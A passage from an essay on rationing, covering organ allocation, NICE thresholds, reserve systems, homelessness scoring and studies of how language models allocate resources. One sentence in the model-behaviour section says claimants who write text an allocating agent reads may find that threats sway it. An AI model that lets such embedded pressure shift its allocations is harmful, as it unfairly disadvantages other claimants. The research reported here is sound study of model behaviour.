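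According to Valapour, OPTN inferred some of the original weights, including the 15% for biology, from several rounds of exercises that revealed people's preferences. Its lung committee then asked for further analysis of how different weights on urgency, survival and distance would affect patients. In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a New York transplant consortium writes that the work took two years and involved nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators. The consortium adds that the committee settled on 10% for distance because a low weight led to fewer deaths among the most urgent candidates in simulations.

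The score seems to have helped some of the people it was meant to help. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the evidence on lungs, finds that access appears to have improved for short candidates, women and some patients whose immune systems reject most donors. Patients with blood type O remained at a disadvantage. Staff also began skipping higher-ranked patients more often and giving lungs to people further down the list.

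OPTN's board responded in November 2025 with an emergency change that raised the weight on distance to 15%. It hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of each list would make the order easier to follow. The case for an emergency was not strong. OPTN's summary of the meeting (2025) reports that departures from the list had already fallen close to their pre-2023 level, and that the short deadline had limited the modelling. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared more deaths among urgent patients.

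Distance now matters much more than the rise from 10% to 15% suggests, because the board also changed how points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor hospital got 8.4 points for distance and one 1,000 miles away got 7.2. The new formula gives them 12.75 and 3.75, so the gap has grown from about 1.3 points to 9. If the board had changed only the weight, the gap would have been under 2 points. Suppose the two patients are alike except that, without a transplant, the more distant one would live only about 100 days of the next year and the nearer one would live the whole year. The more distant patient's lead shrinks from 8.5 points to 0.2. A designer who asks people to approve a set of weights should therefore show them pairs of claimants whose order would change.

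The new score took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment on it until 3 July, according to HRSA (2026), the federal health agency that oversees OPTN. The emergency change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it. Alcorn's *Briefing to the OPTN Board of Directors on Continuous Distribution of Organs* (2023) had set out plans to extend the method to every organ. HRSA told OPTN to pause that work until it had dealt with the departures from the list, according to the agency's *A Year in Review* (2026).

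### A price for a year of health

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service should pay for a treatment by comparing the treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) it adds. It doesn't rank patients. For many years NICE normally recommended treatments that cost up to £20,000 per extra QALY, and wanted stronger reasons for those between £20,000 and £30,000. In December 2025, as part of an agreement with the United States on medicine prices, the UK government announced that this range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 in 2026.

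Since 2022 NICE has also given more weight to QALYs for severely ill patients. It measures severity by comparing the QALYs these patients can expect under existing care with those expected for people of the same age and sex in the general population. The weight depends on the number of QALYs lost or the proportion lost, whichever gives the higher weight.

| QALYs lost | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight |
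|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If a drug costs £20,000 more than existing care and adds half a QALY, its extra cost is £40,000 per QALY, which is too expensive. With a weight of 1.7, the half QALY counts as 0.85 and the extra cost falls to about £23,500 per QALY, which is acceptable.

Using two tests prevents the weights from favouring only the young or only the old. A 25-year-old who expected 50 more QALYs and will get 31 has lost 19, which is enough for the top weight although it is only 38% of the expected total. A 75-year-old who expected 8 and will get 0.3 has lost only 7.7, but that is 96%, so she gets the top weight too. This puts priority to the worst off into practice, while leaving open whether the worst off are the people who lose the most years or those who have almost none left.

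The steps in the table create the same temptation as the old liver classes. At the top of the new range, the highest acceptable price per QALY jumps from £42,000 to £59,500 when the estimated loss reaches 18 QALYs. A company therefore has a reason to present its patients as slightly sicker, or to apply for a slightly sicker group. A weight that rose smoothly would remove the jump but would be harder to explain.

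NICE's threshold works like the price per unit of budget in a constrained plan, but British governments and NICE have set it largely by convention and negotiation instead of calculating it from the budget. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service could produce an extra QALY through its ordinary spending for about £13,000. If that is right, spending £3 million on a new drug at £30,000 per QALY gains its users 100 QALYs, and other patients lose about 230. The estimate relied on spending data from 2008, and economists dispute it. The patients who lose out are hard to identify, so hardly anyone lobbies for them when the threshold goes up.

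A fixed price lets an agent judge each claim on arrival without comparing it with all the others. But it does not keep the agent within budget, as with the price of 0.7 and the budget of 80. The agent would have to raise its price as money ran short, so two identical claims could get different answers in March and October.

### Shares held in reserve

A reserve system sets aside part of a scarce supply for a particular group. For example, an agent with six repair grants could reserve three for outlying villages. If it added points to every villager's score instead, the number of grants villagers won would depend on who applied. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed the idea for rationing vaccines and ventilators in 2020. Their system can include several reserves, each with its own order of priority.

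A reserve can settle disputes that a single ranking makes worse. Planners in Minnesota worried that if key workers came first for ventilators, those workers might use nearly all the supply. With a reserve, key workers could come first for a tenth of the ventilators and have no advantage for the rest. Massachusetts used a similar approach in its COVID-19 vaccine plan, which set aside an extra 20% for hard-hit communities.

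A reserve's effect depends heavily on a detail that few people notice. Suppose the applicants for the six grants alternate in the ranking between villagers and townspeople, starting with a villager.

| Method | Grants to villagers | Grants to the town |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 3 | 3 |
| Three reserved grants first, then three open to all | 3 | 3 |
| Three open grants first, then three reserved | 5 | 1 |

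If the agent hands out the reserved grants first, they go to the three top villagers, who would have won anyway. The remaining villagers rank too low to win the open grants. If the agent starts with the open grants, two of the top villagers win those, and the reserved grants go to three villagers further down.

Boston reserved half the places at each school for children who lived within walking distance, but it filled those places first. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues found that the result was almost the same as having no reserve. The US lottery for skilled-worker visas, which reserves 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities, also used to fill its reserved places first. In 2019 the government switched to filling the unreserved ones first, and expected this change alone to select up to 5,340 more people with those degrees a year. An instruction such as "keep half for the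 villages" is therefore incomplete unless it says whether to award the reserved grants first or last. It should also say what happens to reserved grants that nobody claims.

### Vulnerability scores for housing

US communities that receive federal homelessness funds must assess how vulnerable people are and use the results to set priorities. For years the most common tool was a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index - Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) describes its use in Los Angeles, where more than 75,000 people were homeless in January 2024 and most of the 22,266 units of permanent housing were already occupied. The questionnaire has 35 questions about housing history, risks, daily functioning and health, and gives a score from 0 to 17. People who scored 8 or more used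 to queue in order of score for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager.

The VI-SPDAT's creators have repeatedly said they did not design it to match people to housing. It also relies on what people are willing to tell a stranger about drug use, mental illness and risky behaviour. Someone who distrusts the interviewer may hide the problems that would earn points.

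Cheng, Drayton and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. White clients scored 8.4 on average on the VI-SPDAT, and Black clients scored 7.5. Housing programmes enrolled 17.6% of the white clients and 14.5% of the Black clients. White and Black clients with the same score enrolled at equal rates, so the difference came from the scores. An auditor who checked only whether staff treated equal scores equally would have missed it.

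The score was also a poor guide to risk. A 2018 county analysis found that it did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. By December 2020, the organisation behind the questionnaire had announced plans to phase it out. Los Angeles kept a revised version but now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not who comes first.

Los Angeles also withholds some information about how matching works, partly to stop people from gaming it. This is understandable because the score relies on people's own answers, but it also makes errors harder for honest applicants to spot. Using measurements that are hard to fake, as the liver score does, avoids much of this conflict.

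Allegheny County tried to do this in August 2020 by replacing the interview with predictions from its own records. Three models estimate how likely a person is, over the next 12 months, to go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or addiction crisis, and visit an emergency room at least four times. The county combines the results into a score from 1 to 10. When a person has too few records for a reliable prediction, staff can also give them a short survey based on the most predictive VI-SPDAT questions, and the county uses the higher of the two scores.

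| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took the survey after the change | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those who took the survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

Enrolment rose for both groups, but the gap remained. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups among people the county ranked by the predictions. The gap came mainly from the survey, which White clients were about twice as likely to take, largely because the county had poorer records on them.

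Taking the higher score probably made this worse. The two scores were unrelated among people who had both, so taking the survey gave people a second chance to rank highly. If two unrelated scores were each spread evenly from 1 to 10, either one would average 5.5, but the higher of the two would average 7.15. The county had a good reason for the rule, since a person with few records can look safer than she is, but it could have used the survey score alone for people with few records.

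Some of the gap has other causes. White clients were more likely to be disabled or to have been homeless for a long time, and both affect eligibility. Once Cheng and colleagues accounted for these differences, the racial gap among people who took the survey was no longer statistically significant, though with only 399 surveys the estimate was imprecise. The change also coincided with the pandemic. Their finding that the new tool did not close the gap is more credible because one of the four researchers had led the tool's development.

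Even with a perfect score, someone would have to choose what to equalise. An advisory committee in Los Angeles found that Black clients got permanent supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) uses the city's housing system to show that several common standards of fairness conflict. Suppose two groups of 100 people share 50 homes. A home raises a person's chance of staying off the street from 20% to 80% in the first group and from 10% to 60% in the second. If each group gets 25 homes, about 35 people in the first group and 22 or 23 in the second would stay off the street. To make those numbers equal, an agent would have to give about 14 homes to the first group and 36 to the second. The agent can't equalise both homes and outcomes, so someone has to tell it which to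 aim for.

### Matching households by predicted benefit

Vulnerability scores leave out how much the help would achieve. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, tested what would happen if an algorithm assigned help by benefit alone. They used records of 10,043 households that entered one city's homeless services over 166 weeks, mostly first come, first served. Each household received one of four services: short-term help to avoid losing its home, a place in an emergency shelter, rent assistance, or transitional housing with intensive support for up to two years.

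A statistical model estimated each household's chance of asking for help again within two years under each service. The algorithm then reassigned each week's arrivals, using only the places that were actually available, to minimize the expected number of returns.

| Allocation | Expected returns | Households with a higher risk than before |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2,855 | – |
| Lowest total | 2,611 | 21% |
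| Lowest total, no one's risk rises by more than 5 points | 2,644 | 17% |

The best allocation avoided 244 expected returns, or 8.5%. Kube and colleagues report a smaller improvement, 5.57%, because they compare its predicted returns with the 2,765 households that actually returned. About 35% of households moved to a service that suited them better, and 21% to one that suited them worse. Capping the harm to any one household at 5 percentage points still kept 86% of the gain.

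The safeguard treats the original allocation as the fair starting point. This is questionable when many households got their place by arriving first, because those that were lucky the first time keep most of their advantage.

The households that gained seemed needier. They were more likely to be homeless already, to report a disability and to have called the city's hotline often. Those that lost were more often first-time callers who still had a home, and more of them had children. The algorithm made room partly by moving households from help with staying in their homes to emergency shelters. Its objective counted only whether a household asked for help again, so it gave no weight to the harm to a family of losing its home in the meantime.

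All these figures are predictions. Caseworkers had not assigned services at random, so some of the estimated effects of the services may instead reflect differences between households. Only a trial could show how many returns the algorithm would prevent.

### What people choose when they see predictions

Ordinary people also disagree about whether to favour the neediest household or the one that would benefit most. For *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das and colleagues recruited 458 people online and showed them pairs of homeless households. Only one of each pair could have transitional housing. In the final task, participants saw only each household's predicted risks. Of the 179 given no instructions about what to aim for, 94 mostly chose the household with the better expected outcome and 67 mostly chose the more vulnerable one. About 90% of participants were consistent in their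 choices.

Participants' preferences depended partly on what they had seen in an earlier task, where half had read descriptions of households and the other half had read the descriptions along with predictions. In the final task, those who had seen predictions favoured the better outcome by almost two to one, while those who had seen only descriptions favoured the more vulnerable household by a similar margin.

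The participants were lay people making hypothetical choices, and caseworkers may be harder to sway. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to show staff predictions and leave the moral judgment to them, because seeing the predictions may change which principle the staff apply.

### When caseworkers depart from the rule

In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler studied how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned services to households between 2007 and 2014, before formal scores arrived. They trained a simple model, with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, to predict which service each household would get. One of its rules predicted transitional housing for men with low incomes who had called the hotline before or were under 23. The model was right for 9,481 of 12,546 households. The researchers treated the other 3,065 decisions, about a quarter, as cases in which caseworkers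 had used their discretion.

Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households that the simple rules would have sent to a shelter, and a shelter place to 749 that the rules would have given transitional housing. Each group was less vulnerable than the households for which the rules had predicted the same service. According to the benefit estimates from the earlier matching study, the 688 gained more from transitional housing than a random group of the same size would have, and the 749 lost no more than a random group would have. Caseworkers did not have these estimates, so they seem to have recognised from experience who would make good use of a scarce place.

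That is fairly good evidence that discretion can correct a crude rule, but weaker evidence that the decisions were fair. A much more complex model could predict the caseworkers' choices very accurately. Pokharel and colleagues take this as a sign of consistency, but people can also be consistently biased. Some of the 3,065 cases may not have involved judgment at all, since a caseworker may have had no transitional place to offer that week.

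Discretion worked less well in the other systems. Hospitals used it to move liver patients into intensive care, and transplant staff used it to pass over patients at the top of the lung list. The St. Louis caseworkers divided places among the households in front of them, while each liver hospital competed for organs for its own patients, which is at least one difference that probably matters. A designer has more reason to trust overrides from staff who see all the claimants than from those who represent one.

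Either way, overrides should be recorded. Allegheny County requires staff to give a reason whenever they use the survey. Kube and colleagues cite a New York City programme that let workers overrule its screening tool, and suggest using the workers' reasons to improve later models. If the clinic, the school and the depot each had an advocate who could overrule the agent, a year of such records would show whether the advocates were catching errors or mainly getting more money for their own building.

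## How do language models ration when no rule is given?

Language models often have to decide who should get help from a description of the claimants, with no stated principle to follow. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 tested what models do in this situation or one close to it. Some concluded that models pursue total benefit, and others that they pursue equality.

### Total benefit against equal shares

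In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models play the mayor of a small town and assign tasks to 12 residents. The residents were smaller language models of unequal ability, and each earned a commission for every task it received, even if it failed to solve the task. The tasks came in 63 sequences of 50 and included mathematics problems and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Shi and colleagues measured return as correct answers divided by computing cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts, so an equality score of 1 means that every resident received the same number of tasks.

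| Allocator | Equality | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, the most equal model | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best overall score | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the highest return | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5-High, the least equal model | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| One of those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 |

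Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. All 20 distributed tasks less equally than random choice and achieved a higher return. But even the best model reached only 57% of the return that a simple rule achieved, so a committed utilitarian would have done much better. GPT-5-High distributed tasks less equally than Hunyuan-TurboS and still got a lower return, so some of its inequality did not increase it.

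One cause seems to be misplaced trust in credentials. The mayor saw each resident's scores on standard tests at the start, then its actual results as the work went on. With Grok 4 as mayor, the number of tasks a resident received correlated at 0.88 with its test scores but only 0.26 with its actual returns. Whatever one thinks about equality, that is poor judgment about who does good work. The prompt told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and reported measures of both after each round, so the models had some guidance but no weights for balancing the two aims.

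Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases from medical databases, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked that they were realistic. Each case ended in a choice between two defensible actions, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Each action had a label that the model never saw: respecting the patient's wishes, benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, or justice. When justice was one of the two options, models chose it in 57% to 70% of cases. Those choices were most often labelled "equality", ahead of need and correcting disadvantage.

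Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for equal distribution over patient benefit. But they define equality in terms of whether a very expensive treatment, at $2 million a year for example, takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget, and "patient benefit" covers only the one patient in the case. Suppose that sum would give one child five more healthy years, or give other patients 50 between them. Refusing the child's treatment would count as choosing equality, but a utilitarian would also refuse it because the money does more good elsewhere. Separating the two motives would require cases in which equal division does less good overall.

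### Responsibility without a penalty

Equality can also mean an equal chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The patients are alike except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. B has stopped, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same prospects as Patient A. The patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year.

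In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and the rest left the choice to chance. The models left it to chance 82.6% of the time. But Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B in about a fifth of its answers, far more often than people did.

In a companion experiment, models rated Patient B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. Hosseini and colleagues describe the result as a gap between judgment and consequence. The gap is narrower than those ratings suggest, because models and people agreed less when the questions were about the kidney itself. On whether B would be at fault for not getting it, models averaged 2.9 out of 7 and people 4.8. Models also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide by B's behaviour, at 5.6 against 3.9. The models'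 random choices fit their answers about the kidney quite well.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined written reasoning from five configurations. In 279 answers, a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, and 97% of these answers acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. The researchers sorted the answers by keyword search, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Still, the pattern suggests that the models did not overlook the smoking or the drinking.

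Both patients in this experiment would do equally well with the kidney, so a utilitarian could toss a coin without giving up any expected benefit. In an earlier kidney study by John Dickerson and colleagues, patients differed in age, health and number of dependants, and models rarely chose the coin toss. The preference for random choice in the later experiment therefore appears when patients differ only in blame, and is not general.

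### Finding a fair division and recognising one

In a kidney problem, the prompt lists all three possible answers. Dividing several items is harder because the model has to find a good division itself. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten such problems. They ran each problem 100 times per model and compared the results with people's answers to a 2007 questionnaire. One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

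| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets item 1, the second item 2 and the third item 3, they receive 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person then brings everyone to 45. Among the people surveyed, 55.1% proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of runs, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

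The equal division leaves the third person envious, because item 1 is worth 50 to her. If she gets the money instead, she has 50 and nobody prefers anyone else's share. This envy-free division appealed to 12.7% of people, and among the models only Gemini proposed it, in 4% of runs. Across the ten problems, models tended to propose efficient divisions and often envy-free ones, but rarely equal ones.

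Hosseini and Khanna then had the models choose from four or five ready-made divisions in each of five problems. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama chose it less than 2% of the time, and Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total.

GPT-4o and Claude seem to propose unequal divisions because they fail to find the one they would have picked from a list. The models' explanations support this. In them, the models hand out items one by one to whoever values each most, which tends to produce a high total but rarely an equal result, and they often compare numbers incorrectly. Telling a model to care about minimising inequality did not help much. Even GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17% of its answers. All four models date from 2024. Newer ones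 are far better at arithmetic, so they may well find the equal division more often, though that would not change what Gemini preferred when it could see every option.

An agent could avoid the problem by using ordinary software to compute a menu of candidate divisions and having the model only choose among them. For the budget of 80, the menu might contain the four allocations produced by the claims rules. But whoever writes the menu then decides much of the outcome, because the model can't choose a division that isn't on it.

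Judging a share is different when it is one's own. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 150 people who had each imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Each model stood in for each person in turn, answering the same ten questions in the same order, for about 1,500 answers per model. In one question, the pirate values the whole treasure at 236 and receives a trophy and a jacket together worth 73. That is more than an equal quarter, 59, but another pirate may have received a better share.

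Models gave the same answer as the person they replaced between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (the small Phi-4-14B) of the time, on questions where a guess would often be right. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in any of the six studies, matched 61% of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, which is also where people agree with one another.

Most of the models were harder to satisfy than people. Han and colleagues compared how often people and models accepted shares that met one of three common standards of fairness. People accepted 80% of these shares when they could see only their own items and 86% when they could see everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19%, probably because seeing the other bundles let it find one it preferred to its own. When trading was allowed, every model took more than 80% of the swaps that left both sides at least as well off,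 whereas people took fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most models never did.

### Asking the same question twice

All these percentages are averages over many answers, but an institution usually asks only once. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues tested how consistent a model's priorities are, using real questionnaire answers from households that sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records confidential, they ran two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and an algorithm turned the results into a complete ranking. They ran the procedure twice with each model. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last two columns compare both runs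 with the VI-SPDAT, the vulnerability score discussed earlier.

| Households | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

These are very low figures for a decision about housing. Suppose 100 people compete for ten places, and two runs produce rankings with a correlation of 0.25. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, only about two of the ten winners from the first run would win again in the second, compared with one by chance. With a correlation of 0.48, about three would.

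Pokharel and colleagues also looked for the answers that most influenced each ranking and found little overlap between two runs of the same model. Sometimes an answer that raised a household's rank in one run lowered it in the other. A household's living arrangements and the questions it left unanswered often affected its rank.

The two models also disagreed with each other. All six of Llama's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the VI-SPDAT, while all six of DeepSeek's correlated slightly positively. The rankings agreed no better with St. Louis's other official score, which measures medical frailty, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.16. Random variation between runs can't fully explain this weak agreement with the official scores. If two runs correlate at 0.48, one run could in principle correlate with an outside score at up to about 0.69, but DeepSeek's rankings of single adults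 reached only 0.12 and 0.07.

The prompt may explain some of the mismatch. Pokharel and colleagues asked which household should get transitional housing, then treated the model's choice as the household it judged more vulnerable. A model that chose the household more likely to succeed in housing would then seem to rank vulnerability backwards, which might explain part of Llama's negative figures.

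The models' rankings did not predict caseworkers' decisions well, and for most households the official scores did not either. Pokharel and colleagues measured how often a household that received an intensive service ranked above one that did not, where 50% is no better than chance. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the VI-SPDAT, about 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking, official or not, fell between 51% and 57%.

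Larger models were much more consistent on an easier task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight of them, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, the ten pairs of households that Kube and colleagues had shown to lay people, and asked about each pair ten times. The models seldom changed their answers about a pair. But this task described the households in short tables with a handful of facts, whereas the ranking task used questionnaires of 35 to 54 questions. The two tasks also used different models, so these results don't show whether model size or the amount of detail made the difference.

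A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still change its answer when the wording changes. In the kidney experiment, calling the random option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made little difference. But when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, instead of asking many similar ones in one long session, random choice fell from 83% to 64%. In the pirate experiment, people judged 73% of shares acceptable but would have kept only 31% when offered a swap. Phi-4-14B's figure also fell, from 63% to 26%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%.

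Threats can also make models ration more equally. When Shi and colleagues added a threat of penalties for high inequality to the mayor's instructions, the equality score of the ten models they tested rose by 0.08 on average, while the return fell by about 6. Claude Sonnet 4's equality score moved by 0.23. Appeals to fairness as a value in itself moved the average by only 0.02. If claimants can write text that the agent reads, some will presumably discover that threats influence it.

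Zhao and colleagues report that who makes the final decision has an even stronger influence. The odds that OpenAI's GPT models would side with the patient's own wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. But the content of the cases may explain much of this difference, because each case had only one decision-maker and committee cases are naturally more often about budgets. Testing the models on the same case with three different decision-makers would show whether the decision-maker itself matters.

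### Why the results seem to conflict

Versions of GPT-4o took part in three of the studies. As mayor, it distributed work less equally than random choice would have. In the rare-disease cases, it chose justice about 69% of the time. In the third study, it picked equal divisions from a menu after failing to propose them. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

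A better one is that "equality" had a different meaning, and a different price, in each study.

| Study | What an equal answer meant | Did it lower total benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The same number of tasks for everyone | Yes |
| Hosseini and Khanna | A division worth the same to everyone | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | No outsized share of the budget for one patient | Not necessarily |
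| Hosseini and colleagues | The same chance of a kidney | No |

Models mostly chose equality when it left the total unchanged or may even have raised it, and mostly gave it up when it lowered the total. The clear exception is the menu experiment, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose equal divisions despite the lower total.

Whether the model sees benefits as figures also seems to matter. The best test is in the household pairs, where Pokharel and colleagues kept the households the same but varied the information about them. When models saw only a table of facts, they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. Each model became highly consistent when it saw only the predicted risk of returning to homelessness, given as low, medium or high. Seven of the eight then favoured the household with better prospects, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured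 the more vulnerable one. A model shown only predicted outcomes may focus on outcomes simply because it has nothing else to go on. Lay people who saw the same pairs reacted similarly.

The difference between allocating and judging explains less. It accounts for the menu result and part of the gap between people's and models' views of their own shares. But it doesn't explain the seemingly opposite results of the mayor and kidney experiments, since both asked for an allocation.

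Models do not appear to become more egalitarian when lives are at stake. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment with a lung cancer drug that adds up to ten weeks of life, and with a hip replacement, where nobody would die. Models mostly chose at random in all three cases. They favoured the non-smoker in 12% of lung cases, 16% of kidney cases and 23% of hip cases, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the hip case there was also a practical reason to favour the non-smoker, since smoking slows healing after surgery.

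Nobody has tested models on the clinic, the school and the depot, but these results suggest that a model given the benefit figures would probably aim for a large total and might miss the best one. If it saw only the three names and claims, it might well split the 80 equally. The designer would then have chosen the rationing principle by deciding which columns to include in the prompt.

Some of this evidence is becoming dated, since Hosseini and Khanna used models from 2024 and Shi and colleagues used models released up to September 2025. The kidney study, with models from as late as April 2026, and the pirate study, with GPT-5.6-Terra, are the best guide to recent behaviour. More capable models did not behave more like people in either study. In the sample of written reasoning, the smaller models chose at random in 72% of kidney cases and the most capable ones in 98%. Extended reasoning also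 raised the rate of random choice, from 81.5% to 88%.

### Is disagreeing with most people a mistake?

Some of the behaviour is a mistake by any standard, because the model contradicts itself. It may propose one division and then choose a different one as soon as it sees it, or rank the same households differently on two runs. Four of the six studies compare models' answers with people's, and disagreement there is harder to assess because the people might be wrong.

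In some versions of the kidney experiment, for example, Patient B knew about the risk. In others, B did not know, had no easy way to find out, and lived among people who mostly did not know either. People's average ratings of fairness, responsibility and fault varied by at most 0.6 on the seven-point scale, but the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 when B did not know. The models' answers seem more reasonable here, because it is hard to see why someone should be blamed as much for a risk she could not easily have known about.

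It is less clear whether blame should affect who gets the kidney. Someone who believes in desert can argue that when two claims are otherwise equal, a coin toss ignores the only relevant difference. Persad and colleagues raise an objection to rewarding healthy living that also applies here, which is that nobody can fairly reconstruct how far a person's past behaviour was up to them. The experiment removes part of that difficulty by stating the facts, but a hospital would not have them. None of the five triage rules compared earlier deducts points for having caused one's own illness, so the models are closer to those rules than to the surveyed majority. About 29% of the people surveyed also left the choice to chance. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to describe the difference, not to endorse either side.

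A stronger case for following human opinion doesn't depend on people being right. A public fund belongs to the public, and a company that trains a model has no mandate to replace the public's priorities with better ones, so even a mistaken rule can have an authority that a model's habit lacks. But a survey doesn't confer that authority. The pirate answers came from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who had no reason to think anyone would act on what they said. A model has much more reason to obey a priority rule that a legislature or health agency adopts after hearing objections, even where a survey would favor a different rule.

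People also disagree about how to ration, so models have no single human opinion to match. In homelessness services, the judgments of lay people and caseworkers differ from each other and from official scores. Pokharel and colleagues found that the models were most similar to lay people, who have the least experience. Han and colleagues tried to make two models answer more like people by training them on the pirate answers. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions, but mainly by copying the most common answer, which leaves out minority views. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions dropped by more than 40%.

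Partial agreement can mislead users. A doctor who sees a model agree that a patient is responsible for his illness may expect its recommendation to reflect that, and may not notice when it doesn't. Strictness can also do harm. If a model negotiating for the school holds out for an equal third of the 80, or 26.7, it will reject the 24 the school would get under the proportional rule, though the school's staff might have gladly accepted it. If the clinic and the depot use the same model, the clinic will reject its 16 for the same reason, and the money will go unspent while the roof still needs repair.

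## How should an allocation principle be chosen and stated for an agent?

People who have thought hard about rationing still disagree about how much priority the worst off should get, and about when many small benefits can outweigh a large one. Some countries with public health care appointed national commissions to write principles, but critics found the results too general and unclear to use. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2000) argues that it is easier to agree on a fair process for making the decisions than on principles.

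### Four conditions for a fair process

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update with the same title, give four conditions. Each has a fairly direct counterpart for an agent.

1. Publicity: decision-makers publish the grounds for their decisions as well as the decisions themselves. For an agent, that should include its weights and any written instructions.
2. Relevance: the reasons must be ones that people looking for mutually acceptable terms can agree are relevant. "The school serves more people" passes this test, and "the depot's manager complained the most" doesn't.
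3. Revision: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers reconsider it in light of new evidence or arguments. The school needs a way to correct a wrong figure, and also to object to the rule.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, allows for either voluntary or public regulation.

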